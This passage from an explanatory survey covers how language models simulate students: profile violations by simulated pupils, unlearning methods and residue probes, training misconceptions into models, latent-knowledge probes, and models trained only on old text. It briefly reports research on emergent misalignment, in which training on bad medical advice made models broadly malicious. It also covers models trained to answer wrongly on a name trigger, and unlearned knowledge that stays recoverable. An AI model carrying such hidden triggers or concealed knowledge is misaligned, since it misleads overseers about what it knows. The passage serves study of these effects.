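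These results mainly show that the program follows its settings. An and colleagues chose the probabilities by hand and did not compare the simulated students with real ones. One of their choices, to ignore forgotten definitions, raised accuracy by 14.0 to 19.5 points. The system can link a failed step to a particular wrong answer, but it did so for only 19 of roughly 770 wrong answers. It picked most of the others at random from the incorrect options, so the simulated students rarely showed a recognisable misconception.

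The system is more convincing as a way to stop correct answers from leaking. In all 1,895 cases, the answer in the model's explanation matched the one the program had chosen. However, the check covered only the final answer, so the explanation could still contain ideas that the student should not have. When Ambati and colleagues gave a model a record of what the student knew and let it work out the reply, only about 60 percent of replies fitted the record. The tasks are very different, but explaining a given answer may be easier for models than working out what a student with limited knowledge would say.

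A conversation is harder to control than a multiple-choice test because a teacher can ask questions that nobody has broken down into steps in advance. An and colleagues cite BEAGLE, a simulator of students writing Python programs, as the closest earlier system. BEAGLE also uses a separate mechanism to introduce flaws, and its students had an error-recurrence rate of 86.2 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for a basic prompt. For Raphael's subtraction, the mechanism could be a few lines of code, because his rule gives an exact answer to any problem. The code could work out 351 for 325 − 74 and pass it to the model, but it would not help the model answer when the teacher asks Raphael why he did it that way.

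### Violations in teacher-training transcripts

Raphael is one of the simulated pupils that the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, developed for teachers to practise on. Xu and colleagues examined 130 transcripts of teachers talking to three of these pupils, who gave 3,339 replies in all. In the first lesson, a first-grader adds small numbers by drawing circles and counting on from the first number. In the second, Raphael subtracts. In the third, a fifth-grader called Caleb identifies a mystery powder by testing five properties, without realising that fewer would be enough.

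Human annotators had marked 488 violations of the pupils' profiles, about one for every seven replies. This rate can't be used to estimate how often simulated pupils go wrong, because Xu and colleagues included only transcripts with at least one violation. If the full collection had 1,300 transcripts of similar length, and the other 1,170 had no violations, the rate would be about one in 70 replies. People had already annotated the larger evaluation set these transcripts came from, so the true rate for these simulations should be easy to calculate.

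The selected transcripts are more useful for showing what kinds of violation occur. Four language models sorted the violations into types, and people decided the cases where fewer than three models agreed. A violation could belong to more than one type. The table shows two forms of over-competence, in which the pupil does better than the profile allows.

| Lesson | Violations | Used excluded knowledge or methods | Recognised its own error or learned when it should not |
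|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery powder | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Over-competence accounts for most violations in the subtraction and science lessons, but for less than half in the adding lesson. The difference may be partly due to the model, since GPT-4o played the first-grader in the adding lesson and GPT-5.3-chat played the other two pupils. The adding profile also has some unusual rules that have little to do with surplus knowledge. For example, the pupil must say "That is too many" when a sum goes above 20, but must never say that it can only count to 20.

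Pupils can also do worse than their profiles allow. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, he said he didn't know. By his own rule, he should have written the problem down and answered 150. His reply hid his misconception from the teacher, as a correct answer would have, but a test that checked only for correct answers would miss this failure.

Xu and colleagues relate the general pattern to Yuan and colleagues' competence paradox and to what Fukuhara and Domingue (2026) call "over-knowledge" in student simulation. The second term is useful because it applies even when a simulated student who knows too much is not clearly breaking a rule in its prompt, which can happen when the profile is vague.

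Some of the violations may be realistic. According to his profile, Raphael must not learn to borrow even if the teacher explains it well, because the exercise is meant to give the teacher practice in drawing out a pupil's thinking. A real third-grader might well learn from a good explanation. If Raphael did too, the annotators would be right to mark his reply as a violation of the profile, but the reply would not necessarily be unlike a child's. The study includes no real pupils, so it can't show which violations are also unrealistic.

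When Xu and colleagues repeated the moments that had led to Raphael's leaks, GPT-5.3-chat broke his profile more often after a conversation than in reply to a single question. The rate also rose in the mystery-powder lesson, from 21.6 percent for single questions to between 33.3 and 47.1 percent after a conversation, though these rates were much lower than in subtraction.

In the borrowing results, the model leaked less when it wrote the pupil's side of the conversation afresh than when it received the original, so earlier replies may also contribute to leaks. The original conversations may have contained earlier leaks, and a model can build on a correct step that is already in its input. But the teacher's remarks were sometimes changed to fit the new replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier replies.

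These percentages come from situations where a person had already marked the original reply as a violation, so they are not base rates either. They may also rest on few cases, since they would fit as few as 20 moments from the borrowing lesson and 17 from the science lesson, with three attempts at each. The four language models that judged the new replies were not fully reliable. A manual review of about 200 replies agreed with their majority verdict 81 percent of the time. The judges also knew that the original reply had been marked as a violation, which could have made them stricter. But that should affect single questions and conversations equally, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

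More capable models generally broke the profiles less often, which suggests that the problem does not simply grow with a model's knowledge. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5.5, but it nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 5.5's leaks in Zhang's experiments with hidden speech. Reasoning may help a model work out what a character could have heard, but lead it to the correct answer when it plays a pupil doing arithmetic. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models.

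### Teachers' impressions of simulated pupils

Teachers can compare a model's replies with those of real children, rather than with the written profiles that annotators use. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated sixth-graders in maths during an earlier project. In that project, 90 teachers held 2,861 conversations with GPT-3.5, which first wrote an incorrect solution and then played a student who believed it.

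Some teachers described behaviour that sounds like leakage. The simulated students' knowledge sometimes made large jumps instead of building gradually, and they could be too quick to agree with the teacher and change their whole approach. One teacher said a human student would not immediately abandon their own solution. Teachers also found the language too complex and technical for children, with too many formulas.

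Other complaints had little to do with knowledge. Ten of the 12 teachers found the simulated students rather attentive, while real classes also include children with no interest in being there. Eight noticed a lack of emotion. One teacher remarked that no simulated student said "Forget it. I can't do it. I give up." The simulated students also wrote 68 percent of the words in their conversations, whereas real students contribute between 12 and 34 percent in comparable records. A simulated student could therefore keep perfectly to its knowledge boundary and still give a trainee a poor idea of what teaching is like.

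Inconsistency was less of a problem than one might expect. Two thirds of the teachers said the simulated students sometimes seemed to lose track of the conversation, but just as many said real pupils do this too. One said that children "always contradict themselves".

Despite these complaints, the teachers in the original project had rated 79 percent of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. Those ratings may be a poor guide to whether the students learned at a realistic pace. In the conversations that teachers considered typical, 83 percent of students resolved their confusion, compared with 43 percent in the others. The less typical conversations were also longer, and teachers had to reveal parts of the solution more often. Teachers may have rated these conversations lower because the students kept repeating themselves, a common complaint in their written comments. But they may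 also have found students more believable when the lesson went well.

The interview sample was small and mostly from the UK, and GPT-3.5 is now obsolete. The general problem persists in newer models, at least with ordinary prompts. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared simulated replies with real maths tutoring conversations, and prompting did poorly on both automated measures and human evaluation. Developers who use teachers' ratings to improve a simulation should also check how quickly its students learn. Otherwise, they may select for pupils who understand everything after one hint, because such pupils are satisfying to teach.

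## Removing knowledge from a trained model or training errors into it

Most of the simulated students described so far ran on models whose weights still held all the knowledge the student should lack. A developer with access to the weights can train the model further to remove that knowledge or to add a student's mistakes. Both kinds of training can produce a model that gets questions wrong without being told to. It is harder to tell whether the model has lost the right answer or only learned to give another one.

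### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, which for a single answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A simple way to unlearn is to keep lowering the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. This means minimising

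L_retain − λ · L_forget

where λ controls how much weight forgetting gets.

Training a model to raise its loss on the right answers rewards it for doing worse than random guessing. On a question with four options, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives the right option a probability of 0.9, 1.39 if it guesses at random, and 4.61 if it gives the right option a probability of 0.01. But a model usually needs some knowledge of which option is right to avoid it that reliably.

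Ideally, unlearning would produce the model that would exist if it had never been trained on the forget set. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) explain in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that retraining from scratch without the forget set would produce exactly this model, but is infeasible for large language models. Approximate methods adjust the trained model instead. Some use the formula above, some train the model to prefer other answers to the ones it should forget, and some change only selected parts of the model.

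The ideal makes sense for a document, such as someone's medical record, but works poorly for skills. If developers removed a thousand subtraction exercises from the training data and retrained, the new model would still learn borrowing from the remaining exercises. A forget set for borrowing has to represent a skill that the model learned from material nobody has listed.

Some methods that people call unlearning leave the model's weights unchanged. They add an instruction not to answer, or change how the software picks words from the model's probabilities. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone who can undo the change gets the original model back, so these methods only mask the information. A role prompt masks information in the same way.

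### A Python student made by unlearning

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, used unlearning to build a simulated beginner so that people could learn a subject by explaining it to the model. They gathered 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming from websites and ChatGPT, covering 22 concepts such as lists and functions. They targeted the 16 concepts with the most questions. Of the 1,823 questions on these concepts, 903 were available for the forget set and 730 were for testing. The retain set contained the other 190 or so and all 251 questions on the remaining six concepts.

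The original model, Mistral-7B, answered about 85 percent of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75 percent when the forget set contained 10 percent of the target questions, and to below 50 percent when it contained 40 percent or more. The test questions were not in the forget set, so the training affected more than the questions it used. Song and colleagues give no separate score for the six concepts the model was meant to keep, so it is hard to tell how selective the loss was.

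They then retrained the unlearned models on the correct answers to the unlearned questions. Accuracy rose but did not return to its original level, and it ended further below that level after heavier unlearning. In another version, a second language model coached the unlearned model through its mistakes, and they used the coach's explanations as the training text. Accuracy again partly recovered.

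One test question asks why a programmer would write `raise NewError('msg') from original_error`. The simulated student answered that this hides the original error from users, so attackers can't read it. After coaching, it correctly answered that the command links the two errors so that a programmer can see the underlying cause. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the student had been trained on coaching about that same question. Another model also polished the student's grammar and tone, so some of the fluency was not the student's own.

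### Ignorance or trained error

Song and colleagues did not train the model to be unsure. For each question in the forget set, they replaced the correct answer with three plausible wrong ones, and trained the model towards that target. The gap between a target q and the model's own probabilities p is the KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) · ln[q(a) / p(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. It is zero only when the two match. If the three wrong answers share the probability equally, the target gives each of them a third and the right answer nothing. A student who knew nothing and guessed would give all four options a quarter. Perfect success on the forget set would therefore mean a score of 0 percent, when true ignorance would score 25 percent. The method trains errors in at least as much as it takes knowledge out.

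The overall scores cannot separate the two effects. On questions with four options, a model that knows the answer to a third of them and guesses the rest will score

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2.

A model that knows some of the answers and guesses the rest can score one half, and so can a model that knows half the answers and gets everything else wrong. The guessing model resembles a student with gaps, while the other avoids right answers, as Claude seemed to in Apartsin and colleagues' experiment. Scores for individual concepts would help to tell the two apart.

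Relearning also doesn't settle whether the knowledge was erased, because a real beginner would improve too after studying several hundred answers. Song and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the knowledge was not completely erased, but testing this requires a comparison with a model that never learned Python. If the unlearned model improved faster from the same lessons, it had probably kept some knowledge of Python.

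The study also includes no data from real beginners, so there is no evidence yet that the model's mistakes resemble theirs. The wrong answers in the target had to be plausible, but nobody checked that beginners choose them. Training towards three different wrong answers may also spread out the model's errors, whereas a beginner with a stable misconception would keep picking the option that follows from it. The paper's abstract reports more novice-like responses than prompts alone produce, but its experiments compare the unlearned student only with the unmodified model and leave the comparison with prompts to future work.

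The study shows that a developer can gradually lower a model's accuracy on a subject, and that the effect carries over to new questions. That may be enough for practising explanations of Python, but it isn't enough for a trainee teacher who has to diagnose one particular misunderstanding.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Goel and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten material in models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a passage belonged to the forget set. Much of the material was facts about invented authors, which the models could have learned only from the researchers' training data.

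The audit measures the remaining information in bits. The maximum is one bit, because a passage either was or wasn't in the forget set. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The middle column shows how closely the unlearned model's output matched that of a model trained without the forget set, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Match in output | Information left, in bits |
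|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the forget set | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Also lower it on the retain set | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Preference training (NPO) | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| A variant of it (SimNPO) | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Change internal representations (RMU) | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrain without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Every approximate method left more behind than retraining did, but the amounts vary fivefold, so unlearning sometimes does more than hide knowledge. Output tests do not reliably show how much remains. SimNPO and RMU look equally good in the middle column, and in a Gemma model RMU did clearly worse than SimNPO on output (0.56 against 0.73) but left about half as much information.

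The exact figures need some caution. According to the paper's equations, the information a method removes and the information it leaves should add up to what the original model contained, so the sum should be the same for every method. But for Llama, it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy, since it was the same in all three families of models.

The probe also detects something weaker than knowledge of a fact. A model might process an invented author's name as familiar without being able to supply anything about her. Still, models with more residue were generally easier to restore by known methods, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71, so residue is at least a warning sign that the removed knowledge may be recoverable.

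A model might be able to deduce a fact even if no trace of it remains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that most unlearning methods target individual facts but leave the supporting knowledge intact, so the model can often reconstruct those facts through several steps of reasoning. The paper proposes finding the related facts from which the model could deduce the target and unlearning enough of them to block every such deduction, while preserving unrelated knowledge.

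That remedy could make a simulated pupil less accurate. Raphael is supposed to understand place value and carrying, and a capable model could work out borrowing from them. If a developer removed them too, the model would be less likely to reveal knowledge of borrowing, but it would no longer match Raphael. The audit by Goel and colleagues also concerns facts that models learned in a late round of training. Borrowing appears in much of a model's original training text, so it is probably harder to remove cleanly.

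### Training in one misconception

The opposite approach leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model a wrong rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with algebra in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. Their program generates 16 types of linear equation with worked solutions that are either correct or follow one of 20 misconceptions known from research on pupils.

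Liu and colleagues set two requirements for a simulated student with a misconception. It must give the misconception's answer at least 90 percent of the time where the misconception applies, and the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time where it doesn't. For example, a pupil who multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns 10x = 2(3x + 4) into 10x = 6x + 4 and gets x = 1 instead of x = 2. The same pupil should have no trouble with 4x = 3 + 5, which has no bracket.

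They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters until each solved at least 90 percent of problems correctly, then trained each on between 100 and 3,200 examples of a single misconception. As the models learned the error, they also got worse at problems where it didn't apply. *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (Sonkar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, reports the same pattern and gives figures for individual misconceptions in a Llama model.

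| Misconception | Training examples | Misconception's answer, where it applies | Correct answers, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 3(x + 2) into 3 + (x + 2) | 800 | 89.7% | 23.2% |
| Swaps addition and subtraction | 3,200 | 98.1% | 18.8% |
| Turns 3(4 × 5) into 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 3,200 | 9.4% | 18.8% |

The last row shows the worst outcome, in which the model lost most of its ability to solve equations without acquiring the misconception. Someone who checked only whether the simulated student made mistakes would have counted this as a success.

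Both groups found that mixing in correct examples mostly prevents the error from spreading. One correct example for every four with the misconception, which the papers describe as 25 percent, was often enough. For the misconception in the first row, adding 100 correct examples raised the overall score from 23.2 to 87.4 percent, and the model kept making the intended error.

That score is puzzlingly high. The misconception applies to four of the 16 types of equation, so a model that made the error on 90 percent of those could get at most about 78 percent of all problems right. The reported score may leave out the problems where the misconception applies. Or the model may have solved those problems correctly when the prompt asked for a correct solution, which would mean it still had the right method and had learned when not to use it.

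Liu and colleagues want what they call a tutor model, which should reproduce many misconceptions and still solve every problem correctly when asked. When they trained models on ten misconceptions at once, the errors did not spread. The models' overall accuracy rose from 93 to 98 percent as they learned the errors, even though the training data contained no correct examples. The researchers suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model tell right from wrong reasoning. Such a model has not unlearned anything, but it might play a confused pupil more reliably than one that applies a single wrong rule everywhere.

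The training data had to include worked steps. When it contained only final answers, no model gave the misconception's answer more than 30 percent of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and for several misconceptions the rate was below 1 percent. This makes sense, since a wrong answer alone can fit several rules, as Max's did. But schools mostly record final answers, so suitable data would be hard to collect. Even with 80 worked examples of each misconception, only one in ten misconceptions reached the 90 percent mark, and few classes could supply that many examples.

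Developers can generate the missing steps. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) had a model write faulty reasoning and selected examples with a consistency check. The check was based on the idea that a misconception should lead to a particular wrong answer, and that the answer should point back to the misconception. Training on these examples made models better at predicting the wrong answer that follows from a given misconception. The generated reasoning may still differ from what pupils think, and the check cannot detect a coherent mistake that no child makes.

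Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 algebra study compared its simulated students with real ones. Both studies concern how students solve problems, but a pupil in a lesson must also respond to teaching. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* addresses this separately by training a model on when to accept feedback.

### Looking for the right answer in the activations

If a model has learned to give wrong answers, its activations may show whether it still represents the right ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern in the activations that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values. On yes-or-no questions, answers read from this pattern were slightly more accurate than the models' own, and they stayed accurate when a prompt led the models to answer wrongly.

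In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69. The researchers then trained probes on the Alice prompts alone and applied them to the Bob prompts.

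They scored the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen true example ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. On questions harder than any the probes had trained on, the best method scored 0.79 in Bob's prompts. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one that followed the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of the gap recovered is

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

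or 75 percent before rounding. Without the step up in difficulty it was 89 percent. The probes worked best on the middle layers, and some of those on later layers followed Bob's answers instead.

These models still had to produce the right answer for Alice, so their training favored keeping it. The experiment therefore imitates role-play well, since a role-playing model errs as one character and not as another. It can't show what happens to a model trained only on errors, like the Python student or the algebra models with a single misconception.

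Arithmetic poses a further problem because the activations also contain the numbers in the question, so a probe could learn to calculate the answer itself. If the activations contain 182 and 125, a probe that outputs 57 may be reading an answer the model computed or doing the subtraction. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could often recover the correct result when the model's own answer was wrong, but the researchers concluded that their evidence did not fully support the stronger claim that the model cleanly represented the right answer.

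A successful probe also doesn't prove that a model has more knowledge than its answers show. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect answers. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, picking the answer furthest along this direction scored 66.5 percent on a science test, compared with 44.4 percent for picking the answer the model rated most probable. But the direction had the benefit of labelled examples, and ranking answers by probability is a crude way to elicit a model's judgement. Another version of the paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reports that the direction did worse than the model's own output on tests of knowledge, except on one built around common falsehoods.

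### Role-play and what a model represents as true

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used truth probes to compare shallow and deep ways of giving a model a character. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and measured how it represented false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They scaled the probe scores so that typical false statements scored 0 and typical true ones scored 1.

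Prompting changed what the model wrote but hardly changed these scores. Training the model on 300 in-character answers moved the scores of false claims only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale. A longer procedure, which trained the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, moved them 0.12.

The model's behaviour changed in the same order. When asked whether it was sure of a false claim it had asserted, the lightly trained model stood by the claim 14 percent of the time, and the more deeply trained model 62 percent. The more deeply trained model also relied on the claim in 70 percent of its answers to related questions, compared with 35 percent for the lightly trained one. Light training seems to have given the model a role to play, while deeper training began to change what it treated as true.

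The largest shift, 0.28, came from training models to give bad medical advice. Such training can make a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. These models began to represent false claims about historical atrocities as closer to true. As with the algebra misconceptions, the damage spread well beyond what the training examples covered.

Other evidence suggests that a few turns of conversation can change a probe's readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3, including one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. At the start, a probe separated factual from non-factual answers to questions on the conversation's topic. By the end, it rated the non-factual answers as more factual, even though the researchers had trained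 it to stay accurate when a prompt declared it "opposite day" and reversed the model's answers. Its readings on general science questions barely changed.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The first scored separate statements about a whole era after a description of the character, while the second followed conversations about the same subject as the questions. Lampinen and colleagues also found much weaker changes when similar content appeared as an explicit science-fiction story. But the changes they found in conversations make any single probe reading hard to interpret. Suppose a probe marked "182 − 125 = 63" as true after half an hour with Raphael. The model might no longer represent the right answer, or the probe might have started to track what is true for Raphael.

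### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Ordinary models, with no role and no special training, also carry information about mistakes. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) gave six small models maths questions from the Eedi platform, each with one wrong answer, and trained probes to identify the misconception behind it. The probes picked the right one of 23 misconceptions 41 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent for always picking the most common one. They did nearly as well, at 40 to 45 percent, when the models were given only the question.

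Probes could identify the misconception from earlier layers than they needed to tell whether an answer was correct. But the probes may have relied partly on the type of question, since some questions invite particular mistakes. Kavuri and colleagues add that the probes show only where the information becomes readable, not that the model uses it. The result therefore does not establish that a model can produce a pupil's error without first working out the right answer, which would make the error different from the fudged solutions that Ikram and colleagues describe.

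If a simple probe finds the right answer while the model writes a wrong one, even in contexts the probe was not trained on, the information has probably survived the role or the training. This is evidence against the claim that the model has unlearned the answer, if unlearning means that nobody can recover it. It does not show that the answer influenced what the character wrote, or that any prompt would bring it out. A probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the information is gone, because the model may hold it in a form that the probe cannot read.

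To test for influence, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering the part of the activations that carries the right answer and checking whether the pupil's replies change. To test whether unlearning worked, they would run the same probe on a model that never learned to borrow. Goel and colleagues could make that comparison for invented authors, which is how they know that 0.08 bits is a trace and 0.002 bits is close to none. The comparison matters even more for subtraction, because a probe that does the subtraction itself would find 57 in both models.

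## Models that were never shown the knowledge

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training text. For *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained twelve small models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, on news and on Wikipedia pages as they stood at the end of that year. Someone testing a forecasting method on events in 2016 could use a model trained only on text from 2015 or earlier.

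They also tried a method that took less compute, training the 2022 model further on a billion tokens from an earlier year. The adapted models kept some knowledge from after that year. When adapted to text from two years before new national leaders took office, they gave those leaders' names a much higher probability than models trained only on the older text did. The same was true of "COVID-19" in models adapted to text from before the pandemic.

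Researchers have since trained larger models on much older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text published before 1931.

### What true ignorance looks like

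A model may invent an answer when asked about something absent from its training data. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one. In *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), a model trained on Victorian texts called a computer a "hypertrophied lung".

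A modern model playing someone from the past tends instead to reveal that it knows what came later. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that up to 20 percent of such a model's answers contained disclaimers, for example that something was not yet known in 1914, which nobody in 1914 could have written. The Polish model's ignorance is genuine but not very human, since a real person from 1890 would probably have asked which wall the question meant.

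### Measuring surprise

Researchers can check what a model has not learned by measuring how much a text surprises it. The less probable the model finds a token, the more surprise it adds. The usual measure is bits per byte,

surprise = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / B

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear and B is the length of the text in bytes (an English letter takes one byte). Suppose a 12-byte phrase has three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64. They contribute 1, 2 and 6 bits, so the surprise is 9/12, or 0.75 bits per byte. If the last token had a probability of only 1/1,024, it would contribute 10 bits and the surprise would be 1.08. Dividing by bytes makes the scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

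Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured each model's surprisal on a sentence giving the event and its year. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size, showed no such rise, and its surprisal fell slightly for recent decades. TypewriterLM's surprisal began to rise shortly before 1913, perhaps because most of its training text dates from the 1800s.

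A high surprisal score can reflect unfamiliar words as well as unfamiliar facts. In Kocur's tests, the Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, because each word was common in 1900, while the name of the Soviet secret police, NKVD, scored 8.17. A weak model might also have high scores for every term. Kocur checked for this by comparing the largest model with two modern Polish models on 14 period terms and 14 later terms, each in its own sentence.

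| Model | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Kocur's largest model | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik-1.5B (modern) | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| papuGaPT2 (modern) | 1.50 | 1.22 |

Kocur's model had a lower surprise score on the period terms than the modern models did, so general weakness can't explain its high score on the later terms.

Surprise does not show whether a model can state a fact, so Luo and colleagues also described events to the models and asked for the year and further details. One version of TypewriterLM gave both correctly for 6.2 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of events after it. The second figure is weaker evidence of clean training data than it seems, because a model that recalls so little of what it read would also recall little of any later text that slipped in. The model from *TimeCapsule* got no events right, either before or after its cutoff.

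### Prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Underwood and colleagues compared three ways of producing prose from around 1914. They prompted GPT-4o with passages from the period, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on such passages, and built GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. A separate program estimated when each continuation was written. It dated most of GPT-4o's continuations to the 21st century, even when the prompt contained 20 examples of period prose. The estimates for GPT-1914 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini closely matched those for genuine passages.

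Human experts were harder to fool. They judged answers to questions on topics that people understood differently in 1914, such as beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus. They found 48 percent of the prompted GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for the time, 64 percent of the prompted GPT-4o's and 80 percent of the further-trained GPT-4o-mini's. These scores are hard to interpret because the experts did not rate any genuine passages. In *TimeCapsule*, two scholars mistook about 40 percent of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written text, so even real prose from 1914 might not have scored close to 100 percent.

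A second test avoided this problem by showing experts one genuine passage and three model answers and asking them to pick the genuine one. They picked the genuine passage 56 percent of the time, the further-trained model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent. With random guessing, each would have been picked about 25 percent of the time.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require training on period text from the start. Their experiments support this mainly by showing where other methods fail. The human tests did not include GPT-1914, and experts might have spotted its writing easily because it is less coherent. GPT-4o is an old model by late-2026 standards, and a current one might respond better to prompting.

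### Why chance is the wrong baseline

Models that cannot know an answer can also be used to measure how well an ignorant model scores. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested models that economists might use to interpret central-bank texts. In one test, they gave a model only a date, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether the US economy had grown by more or less than 2 percent at an annual rate. The test covered the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

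They scored the answers by AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen quarter with growth above 2 percent gets a higher score for "above" than a randomly chosen quarter with growth below 2 percent. Suppose a model gives three strong quarters scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two weak quarters scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The strong quarter has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

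A model whose training text ended in 2011 reached 0.64. That text could have included the results for 47 of the quarters, but the model still scored 0.59 on the 53 whose results it could not have included. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to expectations about dates and eras. A model that tends to answer "above" for certain years will do well if growth happened to be strong in those years, even if it was never trained on the figures.

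Luck may explain part of this. The 95 percent interval for the 53 unknown quarters runs from 0.44 to 0.73, and another baseline, which answered each question with a model trained only on earlier years, scored 0.48. Since luck can also raise a score above 0.5, such a score isn't always evidence of memory. The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and the lowest of these is well above 0.5 but barely above 0.64. Still, six of the seven beat the 0.48 baseline by more than chance would explain, so most of them probably remember which years had strong growth.

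Researchers could also repeat the survey experiment in which characters preferred psyllium husk to the invented "Psyllyer humb", using a model that had never read about psyllium. This would show how much of the preference comes from the name alone.

### How later text gets into an old corpus

These comparisons depend on the restricted model having learned nothing from after its cutoff, and later text is hard to keep out of the training data. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library catalogue dated every volume to the first year of the series, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

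Old books can also contain newer introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues list these among the ways later facts can get in, and their model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Transcription software built on modern language models reads old pages more accurately than older software, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Kocur searched the Polish corpus for later vocabulary, publishers' notices and dates, and removed 3,733 documents, including duplicates. The word "Hitler" had appeared in 331 documents. Some dates caused false alarms. For example, a scanner had turned 1289 into 1989 in one encyclopedia, and a loan from 1908 ran until 1968. The audit missed some later text, mostly modern translations of older works. Between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus is known or suspected to be too recent, and the corpus may contain other recent text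 that uses no modern words.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation is another source of contamination. A model trained on old books can only continue text, and the examples that would teach it to answer questions usually come from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues allowed an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked. Levine and colleagues had Claude judge their model's replies, and a smaller version spoke in listicles after this training.

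*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using a language model to discard modern examples that mention real events, people or dates. Most examples remain, since they concern things like formatting, mathematics and code. This is probably good enough for economic forecasting, but it doesn't remove modern style. It wouldn't help with Raphael, because the filter would keep subtraction as "timeless" knowledge.

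### Scarce text and weaker models

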